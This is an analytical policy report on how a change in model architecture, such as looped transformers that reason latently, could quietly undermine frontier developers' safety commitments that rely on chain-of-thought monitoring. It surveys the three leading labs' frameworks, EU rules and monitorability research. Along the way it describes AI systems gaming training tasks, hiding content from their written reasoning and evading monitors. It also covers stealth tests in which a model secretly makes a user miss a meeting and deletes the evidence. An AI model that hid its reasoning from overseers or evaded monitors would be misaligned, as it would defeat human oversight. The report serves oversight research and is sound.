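# Safety commitments that a new model architecture could silently invalidate

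## Background: safety commitments, the tools behind them, and how a commitment can fail unnoticed

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish promises about how they will keep those models safe. A company may promise to test each new model for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, to monitor the model for signs of deception while it works, or to withhold a release if the tests go badly. Governments have begun to write similar duties into law. In this report, a safety commitment is any such promise or duty, whether it appears in a company's own policy, a code of practice or a statute.

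A safety commitment is only as good as the tests and monitors behind it, because nobody can tell that a model is harmless just by looking at it. Some of these methods work only because current models share a basic architecture, meaning the operations a model applies, their order, and how information passes between them. If a developer changes the architecture, a method can stop working while the developer still follows the commitment that depends on it to the letter.

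### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes a neural network as layers of simple connected units, where each connection has a strength called a weight. Training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs but leaves the architecture unchanged. A developer can therefore change a model's behaviour a great deal without changing its architecture.

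A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own ID number. A book chapter from the technical publisher Manning describes the process in seven steps, summarized here. The software splits the existing text into tokens, converts each token into a long list of numbers, and adds information about the token's place in the sequence. The lists then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each position's list using information from earlier positions, and a second operation transforms each list separately. The intermediate numbers are called the model's activations. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, uses the scores to pick one token, and adds it to the text. It then repeats the process with the longer text.

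A forward pass is one trip through all of a model's layers, and each pass produces one token. In an example from another Manning chapter, a model given the words "Hello, I am" runs one full pass to add the next token and another to add the one after that. The small model in that chapter has twelve layers. Large models have more, but the number is fixed in advance, which limits how many computing steps a single pass can perform in a row.

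A single pass through a model's layers allows little computation for a hard problem. Models get around this limit with the chain of thought (CoT), the text a model writes for itself before it answers or acts. Every token goes back in at the first layer, so a model can write down an intermediate result in one pass and use it in the next. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down your working on a scratchpad.

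The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answers immediately says "a sugar cube" and defends that answer line by line. A reasoning model, which is specially trained to write long chains of thought, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, checks them against the clues, and correctly chooses the coffee bean. A person or another program can read everything written between the question and the answer.

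The chain of thought is also fairly candid. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and various research institutes, points out that developers mostly reward a reasoning model for its final answer and leave the chain of thought alone. The chain of thought can therefore contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat. It is not a full record, though, because much of what happens in the model's activations is never written down.

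### Four families of safety tool

A safety tool is any method a developer uses to show that it is meeting a commitment. These tools fall into four families, which are easiest to tell apart by their inputs.

A capability evaluation scores the model's answers and actions on a set of tasks, for example by counting the software vulnerabilities it finds or the virology questions it answers correctly. Behavioural tests of alignment examine what the model does in a staged situation where it could deceive or sabotage. A CoT monitor checks the reasoning text, usually together with the actions. The fourth family works on the model's activations. It includes probes, which are small classifiers trained to recognise a pattern in the activations, such as one that tends to accompany deception, and interpretability techniques, which try to explain what the network is computing.

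Developers use these tools at different stages. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, divides oversight into auditing before deployment, monitoring during use, and investigation after an incident. Evaluations and behavioural tests belong mainly to the first stage and CoT monitors to the second. No human could read everything a busy AI agent writes, so one frontier model usually monitors another, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). How well this can work depends on the monitor and on the observed model's monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which overseers can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other available evidence.

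None of the four families is very strong on its own. The *International AI Safety Report* rates CoT monitoring as an effective way to spot flaws in a model's reasoning, but says it can be unreliable. It also finds that current monitors of internal computation lack robustness, and that scores on tests before release do not reliably predict what a model does afterwards. It recommends "defence-in-depth", the usual approach in safety engineering, which combines several independent safeguards so that one can fail without disaster. But two safeguards that depend on the same fact about the model's design are less independent than they look, because one change to the design can disable both.

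### Frameworks, safety cases and audits

Developers set out most of their commitments in a safety framework, a published policy that states which dangers the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level of capability. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the twelve define thresholds of dangerous capability, nine give conditions for halting a deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. A typical clause commits the developer to tighten security, restrict deployment and monitor use in real time if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice build a chemical or biological weapon. Most of these commitments are voluntary, and the *International AI Safety Report* cites a study that found companies had honoured earlier voluntary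 pledges unevenly.

A framework covers a whole company, while a safety case covers one system. In the established definition from safety engineering, given in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) breaks a safety case down into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Scope is the most relevant here because it sets the conditions under which the argument holds.

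Buhl and colleagues' illustrative sketch of a safety case lists the model's architecture under scope, as part of the description of the system. It also has an expiry clause, which requires the developer to write a new case once the model's capabilities have grown past a stated buffer that allows for better prompting and some further training. A redesigned model with similar test scores would arguably fall outside the description without triggering the clause. The sketch shows how easily a safety case can record an assumption without requiring a review when that assumption stops holding. However, Buhl and colleagues do not offer it as a sufficient safety case, and one sketch is weak evidence about anybody's practice.

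In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. Because an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, they propose that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. Today's best practice reaches the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

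### Silent invalidation

A commitment that depends on a safety tool hangs from a chain with four links:

1. The commitment: what the developer promised, in the words of the promise.
2. The factual claim: what has to be true for the promise to protect anyone.
3. The tool: the test or monitor whose results support that claim.
4. The assumption: what has to be true of the model for the tool's results to mean what people take them to mean.

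Silent invalidation happens when a commitment's wording still holds but the assurance behind it is lost, and no rule requires anyone to notice. The fourth link breaks while the first stays intact, so nobody has obviously broken a promise, and the developer has no obligation to retest the tool.

A developer might commit to monitoring its most capable model for deception whenever the model works inside the company's own systems. This commitment rests on the factual claim that if the model tried to deceive its overseers, the developer would probably find out in time to intervene. The tool is a CoT monitor, which Korbak and colleagues describe as an automated system that reads a model's chain of thought and other relevant information and flags anything suspicious, so that the developer can block the action or look more closely. Such monitors have caught misbehavior before, including by models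 that wrote "Let's hack" when exploiting flaws in their training tasks. The approach relies on the assumption that a model must write down hard planning in language the monitor can follow.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to believe the assumption. The first, propensity, is that models tend to think out loud even when they don't need to. This is the weaker reason, because the habit can change. The second, necessity, is that models cannot do some tasks without writing out their working. This necessity comes from the architecture. In a later talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) stressed that the claim is specific to transformers, where the results of an upper layer can get back to a lower layer only through the visible tokens.

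Some experimental evidence supports this. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) gave models a star-shaped puzzle with several equally long branches running out from a centre. The model sees the connections and the name of the node at the tip of one branch, and has to name the first node on the way there. The branches look alike from the centre, so the model has to trace the path or guess, and longer branches take more steps to trace. Without writing out their working, a tiny transformer trained from scratch managed three steps, and fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen3-32B managed five. GPT-5.4, with its reasoning switched off and a few worked examples in its prompt, managed seven. Models trained to write out the path solved twenty-step puzzles, the longest in the experiment, after only 20 rounds of training updates.

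The gap is large, but transformers can handle more than seven steps. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers handled at least fifteen in a single pass, because their training mixed easy puzzles with hard ones and let them learn the method gradually. On this evidence, models rarely discover a long silent plan when training rewards only the final answer. Star-shaped puzzles are also very different from planning a deception. So the assumption has decent support for ordinary transformers under ordinary training, but nobody has proved it.

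Now suppose that the developer's next model runs the same layers several times before it produces each token, a design called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer. The model can carry a plan further in its activations before it has to write anything down, which is a step towards what researchers call latent reasoning. The monitor still reads every line. Its logs are complete and may even show fewer alerts than before, which looks like an improvement. The developer is still literally monitoring its model for deception, but the reason for trusting the monitor has weakened by an unknown amount, and the factual claim is now a guess. Press reports attribute this design to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, although the company has not categorically confirmed it.

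This doesn't mean that the new model is deceiving anyone. It may still write out its plans even when it doesn't have to, or the loop may be too short for it to do hard planning without the text. Silent invalidation means that the developer no longer has grounds for confidence in the tool, although the tool may still work. The only way to find out is to re-validate it by testing again, on the changed model, whether it still detects what the developer relies on it to detect.

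A promise of a result, such as "we will detect deception", can fail as quietly as a promise to follow a process if the only tool that could reveal the failure has stopped working. A developer asked how it knows that it would detect deception will point to its monitor, and to tests of that monitor on the previous model. A lawyer might object that a monitor which cannot detect deception is not monitoring for deception at all, so the developer has broken its promise. That objection would have force if the promise named a result, and Buhl and colleagues do insist that a safety case must be about outcomes and not about following a process. But the developer would still need a working tool to discover that it had broken the promise.

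The fourth link usually consists of several assumptions. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions for chain-of-thought monitoring: the chain of thought has to exist and be necessary for complex reasoning; people have to be able to read it; it has to reflect the computation the model actually performed; the monitor has to catch harmful behaviour in it; and reading it has to add something over watching actions alone. A move to latent reasoning undermines the first condition, which makes the other four largely irrelevant. They warn that without disclosure, such a shift "could proceed gradually with no external signal until monitoring failures occur".

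Writers on assurance, the discipline of showing that a system deserves trust, have described a similar problem. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) uses the term "evidence decay" for a system that once passed but no longer merits the same claim because its operating context has changed. This idea is broader than silent invalidation, since it covers stale memory and shifting data sources as well as new models. It also doesn't require a promise, whereas silent invalidation always involves one that somebody can still point to as kept. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for continuous assurance, proposes that developers record which components each piece of evidence depends on and how critically. A major change to a critical component invalidates the evidence, while the same change to a peripheral one requires only a review. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) similarly proposes that an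 update reopen only the links in an argument whose object, conditions or assumptions it changes. Both schemes work only if someone has already written the assumption down. The assumptions most likely to be missing from the record are those so familiar that nobody thinks to state them, such as "the model is an ordinary transformer".

### Failures that look similar

In an open breach, a developer promises to run a monitor and does not run it, and anyone with access to the logs can confirm this. That is a different problem from a monitor that runs but cannot detect what it is meant to catch. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026, the problem was that monitoring was not running. Davies and Bearman recount that OpenAI has said its chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been on. Whether or not this broke any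 promise, the clear remedy is to turn the monitor on.

Silent invalidation also differs from amending a commitment. All twelve frameworks in METR's survey provide for their own revision, and if a company weakens a commitment this way, critics can compare the old and new texts. Such a comparison can't reveal silent invalidation, because the text of the commitment doesn't change.

The *International AI Safety Report* explains that a benchmark is saturated when so many models score near the top that it no longer separates them. This failure is visible in the scores. In tests for dangerous capabilities, at least, it also errs on the side of caution, because a top score is unlikely to persuade anyone that a model is incapable. When the chain of thought no longer reflects a model's reasoning, a CoT monitor errs the other way by reporting that nothing is wrong.

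The cases hardest to tell apart from an architecture change are those where training weakens the tool and the architecture stays the same. Korbak and colleagues list training separately from new architectures and describe several forms of the problem. Long reinforcement learning (training by reward) may move the chain of thought away from readable English, and rewards for reasoning that looks good may teach a model to leave out the incriminating parts. The fourth link breaks while the commitment's wording still holds, and the result looks much the same from outside as it does after an architecture change. The distinction matters in practice because a rule that requires new tests after a change of architecture would miss a monitor weakened by training, and a ban on training against the monitor would not address a looped transformer. As a rough guide, training affects a model's habits and how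 readable its chain of thought is, while architecture affects how much it needs to write at all. The line is blurred, however, since in the star puzzles a different training recipe also changed how far a model could plan without writing out its steps.

Greater capability can have the same effect. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that when AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning, recent models did this better than earlier ones. They still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words, and the test covered only models under explicit instruction, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises a similar concern about Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the stealth and the awareness of its own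 situation that it would need to cause severe harm covertly. The outside reviewers replied that developers are actively working to add many of the underlying abilities because they make products more useful, and that the case should specify what observed behaviour would make it invalid. Thresholds and repeated evaluations do at least exist to detect growth in capability.

A single release can combine a new architecture, new training and greater capability. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all disclosed new difficulties in monitoring their latest models, but the press reports they cite of a changed architecture concern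 only GPT-6 Astra. Architecture is therefore unlikely to explain the whole decline. Measuring its contribution would require two models that differ only in architecture, and commercial releases do not come in such pairs.

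## Which methods the developers' safety frameworks rest on

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all rewrote or extended their safety frameworks in 2026. Most of the commitments concern dangerous capabilities, and fewer concern models that might deceive their overseers. The commitments about deception rely on the chain of thought, so a new architecture could silently invalidate them.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) centers on Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. Version 3.1 adds Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower and cover harm that is significant but not severe.

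OpenAI works under two frameworks. In its *Preparedness Framework*, the company promises not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a "Critical" threshold, the promise also covers development. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company sets out its safeguards, and the evidence that they work, in Safeguards Reports. An internal group of leaders reviews these reports and makes recommendations, which top management can reject. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. When OpenAI (2026) announced it, the company wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation".

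Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

OpenAI also has an ongoing commitment not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models, according to its paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. This means that the company does not reward or punish a model in training for what it writes while thinking.

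The table lists the main commitments and the methods they rest on. The fourth column gives what must be true of a model for each method to work. Its entries are mostly inferred, because the frameworks seldom state these conditions.

| Developer | Promise | Tool, named or implied | What has to be true of the model | What triggers a new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Assess dangerous capabilities before a new frontier model's first external release | Capability evaluations | Testers can get the model to do its best | A new frontier model, or a material gain in capability in a later version |
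| Google DeepMind | Keep the risk acceptable once a model is capable of stealth | Tests of stealth, then CoT monitoring where necessary | The model cannot carry out a hard covert plan without writing it down | "Periodic" assessments, with no stated interval |
| OpenAI | Hold back a model at the "High" threshold until safeguards are sufficient | Capability evaluations and tests of safeguards | Testers can get the model to do its best | Evaluations before deployment |
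| OpenAI | Keep the risk of losing control of a model within acceptable levels | Evaluations of deception, including evasion of CoT monitoring | Testers can notice when the monitor misses something | Grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risk no longer holds, plus a check every six months |
| OpenAI | Put no direct training pressure on the CoT | CoT monitoring, which the promise protects | The model still needs the CoT for hard reasoning | None, but system cards report the measurements |
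| Anthropic | Maintain protections against help with chemical and biological weapons | Classifiers, attack testing by experts, bug bounties | Harmful help comes out as readable text | Regular Risk Reports |
| Anthropic | Publish an assessment of the risk from misaligned models | Alignment tests, internal monitoring, interpretability | Misbehaviour leaves evidence that these tools can find | A Risk Report every three to six months, or a significant rise in capability or risk |

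### From weapons to deception

The promises about weapons are the least exposed to a change in architecture. Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers. Someone who wants to make a weapon needs instructions in words, so the model has to output them as text, and a classifier can screen that text however the model produced it.

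Even here, the model's design makes some difference. Anthropic's 2024 plans for these classifiers called for the output classifier to update its score as the model generated tokens. A text diffusion model drafts a block of text at once and refines it over several passes, so it produces no steady stream of finished tokens to score. Anthropic would have to check completed blocks instead. That sounds like a manageable engineering change, and Anthropic would be likely to notice the need for it because the old classifier plainly wouldn't fit the new model.

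Capability evaluations are somewhat more exposed to a change in architecture. They score what a model achieves, regardless of how, but a low score means little unless the testers got the model to do its best, and how to do that depends on the design. Anthropic's 2024 review of its own compliance found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting. With a looped transformer, testers might also have to find out whether extra passes through the layers make the model more capable. Google DeepMind aims to supply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" in its tests, where scaffolding means the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. OpenAI treats a one-off measurement as a lower bound on what a model can do. Both policies are sensible, but neither specifies what to try on an unfamiliar design.

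Commitments about deception are the most vulnerable to a change in architecture. A model that hides its intentions can still behave well in a test, so the developer needs evidence of what the model is thinking, and the easiest evidence to get is the text it writes.

### Google DeepMind's two-step plan for scheming

A scheming model knows that its goals conflict with its instructions and deliberately works around safeguards. Google DeepMind's researchers set out a plan for this danger in 2025. As long as models are poor at scheming, the company can argue that they are unable to cause severe harm that way. Once that argument fails, the company turns to monitoring the models' chain of thought.

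The inability argument concerns a model's stealth, which is its ability to reason about oversight and get around it, and its situational awareness, which is its ability to learn about its own circumstances and use that knowledge. The researchers expected ordinary precautions, such as code review and security monitoring, to stop any schemer less stealthy than a top human, and they built tests to see how close models were to that level.

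In one stealth test, the model works as a personal assistant with a secret side task of making the user miss an important meeting. It has to read the reminder email, reply to it, delete it, and then remove the evidence from a log that the user might check. Models read the email and sometimes deleted it, but almost never replied to it or cleaned the log. Human participants always completed the first three steps and often remembered to clean the log. The most capable models of May 2025 passed two of the five stealth tests and two of the eleven situational awareness tests.

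This part of the plan doesn't depend on a particular architecture, because the tests measure whether a model can do something it shouldn't without being caught. A looped transformer that could plan silently should score higher on them, and developers could treat the higher score as a warning. But a model that failed the tests on purpose would look harmless, and the chain of thought is an obvious place to look for signs of that. A change of architecture could therefore weaken the inability argument indirectly, by making those signs harder to find.

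The monitoring step is much more exposed. The researchers rested it on three claims, which they called necessity, monitorability and automatability:

- A model must use its chain of thought to work out how to do something both difficult and harmful without getting caught.
- If it does, a reader can tell from the text that the model is up to something.
- Software can do this reading at scale about as well as a human auditor.

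The argument doesn't require the text to be a faithful record of the model's computation, so it avoids a common objection to CoT monitoring. The dangerous reasoning only has to appear somewhere in the text. But this means the argument depends almost entirely on the necessity claim, which requires a limited architecture. A looped transformer may be able to finish its plan before it has to write anything. The monitorability and automatability claims both assume that the plan is in the text, so they don't help with a model that can leave it out.

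The researchers called the approach promising only as long as models continue to reason in natural language, and they expected that future systems might become able to scheme mainly through internal computation. They also designed a stress test that could be used to re-validate the approach. Testers pick tasks that a model does well only when it can write out its reasoning, then prompt or train the model to disguise that reasoning and check whether the monitor still catches it. Some 2025 models could solve advanced chemistry problems while appearing to think only about physics, but only with a lot of help from the testers.

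Choosing the tasks for a new architecture would itself be informative. If many tasks that used to require written reasoning no longer did, necessity would be failing, even if the monitor performed well on the rest.

Google DeepMind's framework defines a Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness, which a model reaches when the company can no longer rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. The company promises to periodically assess the remaining risk from any model that reaches this level. If the company finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it will add safeguards, "such as chain-of-thought monitoring on high-risk deployments". The framework does not make this safeguard conditional on how the model reasons, as the researchers do.

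The company can also accept the risk without the monitor if it judges that a model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. It still needs some reason to believe that a model which seems well behaved really is, and reading the chain of thought is one of the few ways to get one. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, rates the new version as an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

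### OpenAI's promises about the chain of thought

OpenAI is the only one of the three to include chain-of-thought monitoring in the definition of a threshold. Its Frontier Governance Framework sorts the risk of losing control of a model into three tiers. A Tier 2 model does complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, "including the capability to evade chain of thought monitoring". A Tier 3 model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and its overseers can no longer reliably detect or rule out an escape from their control, even by monitoring its chain of thought. OpenAI describes the tiers as exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself.

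These definitions are hard to apply to a model that reasons silently. Evasion suggests a model that fools its monitor, whereas a looped transformer might simply have less to write down. On a broad reading, such a model still has the "capability to evade", so a change of architecture could help push a model up a tier with no gain in skill, and OpenAI's framework would be the most sensitive of the three to architecture. On a narrow reading, the model has to demonstrate evasion in a test, and a tester who relied on the chain of thought might never see it. To settle the matter, OpenAI would need a way to catch bad behaviour without the monitor, such as staged tasks in which the testers already know what the model did.

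The promise not to train on the chain of thought protects the monitor only from threats that come from training. OpenAI could keep this promise and still weaken the monitor by looping the layers of its next model.

To track how well monitoring continues to work, OpenAI committed to reporting monitorability and controllability in its system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and safeguards at release. It began with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Controllability is a model's ability to shape its own chain of thought in ways that make it harder to monitor.

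OpenAI's researchers measured controllability with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an established benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. All thirteen models tested did badly, and no frontier model complied more than 15.4% of the time. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were failing to comply, but continued anyway. Among open models, larger ones did somewhat better. Longer reasoning reduced compliance, and one model's score fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning.

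This is somewhat encouraging, because a model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase probably can't hide a harmful plan in it either. However, the test measures how well a model can control the reasoning it writes, not how much of its reasoning it needs to write. A looped transformer could score just as low on controllability while doing its most important reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI itself warns that low controllability doesn't guarantee monitorability.

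A drop in the monitorability score from one system card to the next might therefore be the first sign of trouble that outsiders get. OpenAI's commitment here is only to report the score. It did not state a limit on how much monitoring it was prepared to lose until September 2026, the month it released GPT-6 Astra.

In November 2026 OpenAI moved to safety cases. Its earlier Frontier Governance Framework was a step in that direction. In it, OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". This is the most useful phrase in the three frameworks for the problem of silent invalidation, because a change of architecture is such a condition. But someone has to identify this condition, record it and check it. OpenAI decides which conditions to include, with advice from its internal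 safety group and, where it sees fit, outside experts.

### Anthropic's move from rules to arguments

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic weakened this promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

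Anthropic's policy gives a collective action problem as the reason for the change. If one developer paused to add protections while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Much of the policy now consists of regular Risk Reports and a roadmap of public goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI judged that being honest about constraints was better on balance than keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice. GovAI thinks that whether the change does any good depends on how Anthropic implements it and how other companies react.

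The rewrite gives outsiders fewer fixed rules to hold the company to, but it can also help them notice silent invalidation. A Risk Report has to set out Anthropic's reasoning about how large the risks are and whether the benefits justify them, and readers can question the premises. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) begins its case on misalignment with the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which the commentary *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains as the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Many later claims depend on this one because they rely on the absence of observed misalignment as evidence that there is none, which is sound only if a misaligned model would have left something to observe.

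An earlier risk report from Anthropic came closer to stating the architectural assumption. One of its main claims was "Limited opaque reasoning and agentic capabilities", where opaque reasoning means reasoning that people can't read. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about Claude Mythos Preview, also has a section on opaque reasoning among the model's relevant capabilities. None of the three companies' frameworks includes anything so direct. The August report gives as one of its limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale", and a new architecture could cause a similar jump without a change in scale.

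The Responsible Scaling Policy mentions model architecture once, as an example of the proprietary details that external reviewers must keep confidential. Those reviewers receive Risk Reports with few or no redactions, so a reviewer might learn that the design had changed and publicly criticise Anthropic's reasoning about the risk, but be unable to tell readers what the change was.

### Would a new architecture trigger new tests of the tools?

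None of the three frameworks names a change of architecture as a trigger for new checks. If a developer trains a model with a different architecture, but uses the same amount of computing power as before and gets similar scores, whether it has to check that its safety tools still work depends on the frameworks' more general wording.

Google DeepMind promises a capability assessment "prior to the first external deployment of a new frontier AI model". It counts two versions as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, so a model trained from scratch on a new design counts as new, and the company has to test its capabilities. If the model has reached one of the framework's levels, the company also has to assess how robust its safeguards are, partly by testing them. This is the closest the framework comes to requiring re-validation, but it applies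 only once a model reaches a level, and it doesn't stop the company from citing a monitor's results on an older model.

The duty is weaker if Google DeepMind alters the architecture of an existing model and trains it a little further, because the result could count as a later version of the same model. The company then has to reassess it only if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and the company believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. It judges whether there has been a gain from factors such as provenance, size, modality (whether a model handles text, images or sound, for example) and scores on general benchmarks. Architecture is not among the examples, and the clause does not require a reassessment if the scores are similar.

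OpenAI evaluates the capabilities of every model in scope before deployment, and its risk assessment includes how well safeguards work. This general commitment doesn't oblige OpenAI to retest any particular monitor. For models subject to EU law, another clause requires the company to update its report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the basis for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". The clause's examples are a change in capabilities through further training, riskier uses of the model, and a serious incident.

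A change of architecture could arguably qualify too. OpenAI researchers co-wrote the 2025 position paper on why monitoring depends on architecture, so the company could hardly claim not to know this. But when it reviews the report every six months, it will not consider an update necessary if capabilities have not materially changed, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice. A redesigned model with similar scores could easily appear to meet both conditions.

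Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a separate risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model that is "significantly more capable", which a redesigned model with similar scores is not. A separate trigger covers internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any the company has publicly analysed. A redesign that weakened monitoring could meet that test, but only if Anthropic suspected the problem and concluded that it had raised the risk.

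Otherwise Anthropic covers the model in its next Risk Report, which must discuss how effective the safeguards are. Anthropic also promises to keep its practices in line with what a report describes, or to report noteworthy deviations. If a new architecture silently invalidated a monitor, Anthropic would have no deviation to report, because it would still be running the same monitor in the same way.

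Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", or after six months of accumulated improvements from post-training (training done after a model's initial run). Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. The current policy gives the example of a threefold increase in each, which makes a ninefold increase overall. An architecture that made training four times as efficient would therefore have triggered an assessment with no extra computing power. A design that moved reasoning out of sight without changing efficiency would not have met the fourfold threshold, so Anthropic could have waited for the six-month limit. The current policy has replaced that threshold with less precise wording, which also measures growth in capability.

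The example may be artificial, since companies change architectures to get better models, and a better model will usually set off a capability trigger anyway. But a company may also adopt a new design because it delivers the same ability more cheaply. Even when the trigger goes off, it mostly leads to capability tests, and a developer could run all of them without learning whether its monitor still works.

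### Thresholds without named benchmarks

None of the three frameworks ties a threshold to a single named benchmark. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" that can draw on test results, expert assessments and other information. OpenAI fixes scores in advance for some of its evaluations, but it treats a high score only as a sign that a model may have reached a threshold. The company then makes a judgment from all the evidence.

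Anthropic's history shows why developers avoid naming tests. Its first policy specified evaluations in advance. By 2024 the company had swapped its placeholder tasks for testing autonomy for ones it considered better, and then had to acknowledge that the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. The 2024 version replaced prespecified evaluations with an "affirmative case" that a model is far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explained that predefined tests may miss emerging risks, and that its most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve each one beforehand.

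This flexibility is useful when an architecture changes, because a developer can replace an unsuitable test without amending its framework. But the developer can also keep the unsuitable test, and an outsider would find it hard to show that doing so broke a rule.

### The Frontier Model Forum's recommendations

The developers had published advice on this problem before they wrote their current frameworks, through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In its January 2026 issue brief on chain-of-thought monitorability, the Forum acknowledged that monitorability plausibly depends on the architecture, particularly for hard and complex reasoning. It added that monitoring will miss harms that don't require complex reasoning.

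The Forum made four recommendations:

- Developers should create and publish standard evaluations of monitorability, and report the results in model cards as appropriate.
- All else equal, they should avoid training chains of thought to "look nice". For the same reason, the Forum does not recommend publishing chains of thought, since publicity would create pressure to tidy them up.
- All else equal, they should prefer architectures that need the chain of thought for serial reasoning, until interpretability offers similar insight.
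- They should treat monitorability as a key safety feature when they choose algorithms, data and architectures. A developer might, for instance, turn down a small gain in capability that would make the chain of thought much harder to read.

OpenAI's commitments on training and on system cards correspond closely to the first two recommendations. None of the frameworks that the three companies published or revised later in the year includes the preference about architectures. Commercial pressure may be part of the reason, but the recommendation is also hard to turn into a rule. The Forum describes several of its recommendations as one consideration among many, which other considerations may override. For example, process supervision, a method of training models on their reasoning steps, might improve safety overall even if it made the chain of thought less reliable. A company could decide in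 good faith that the benefits of latent reasoning outweigh the drawbacks and still be following the advice. The brief contains no recommendation to retest existing monitors after such a decision, or to tell anyone that the architecture has changed.

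## What laws and codes of practice require when a model's design changes

Under their own frameworks, developers can change a model's architecture without checking that their safety tools still work. The law is somewhat stricter in Europe but hardly stricter in the United States. The European Union's code of practice requires developers to describe a model's architecture to the regulator and to consider architecture when comparing a new model with an old one. California leaves each large developer to decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Bills proposed in Congress might do more, but none is law.

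### The EU's Model Report

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", which it defines as risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties began to apply in August 2025. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 by evaluating models, restricting access to them, and fining developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

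The Act gives little detail about how to assess the risks. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) provides that detail. Companies choose whether to sign the Code, and following it is not conclusive evidence that they comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, only harmonised standards can give a developer a presumption of conformity, and the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models. The Commission points developers to the Code instead, so for now the Code is the best guide to what the Act means in practice.

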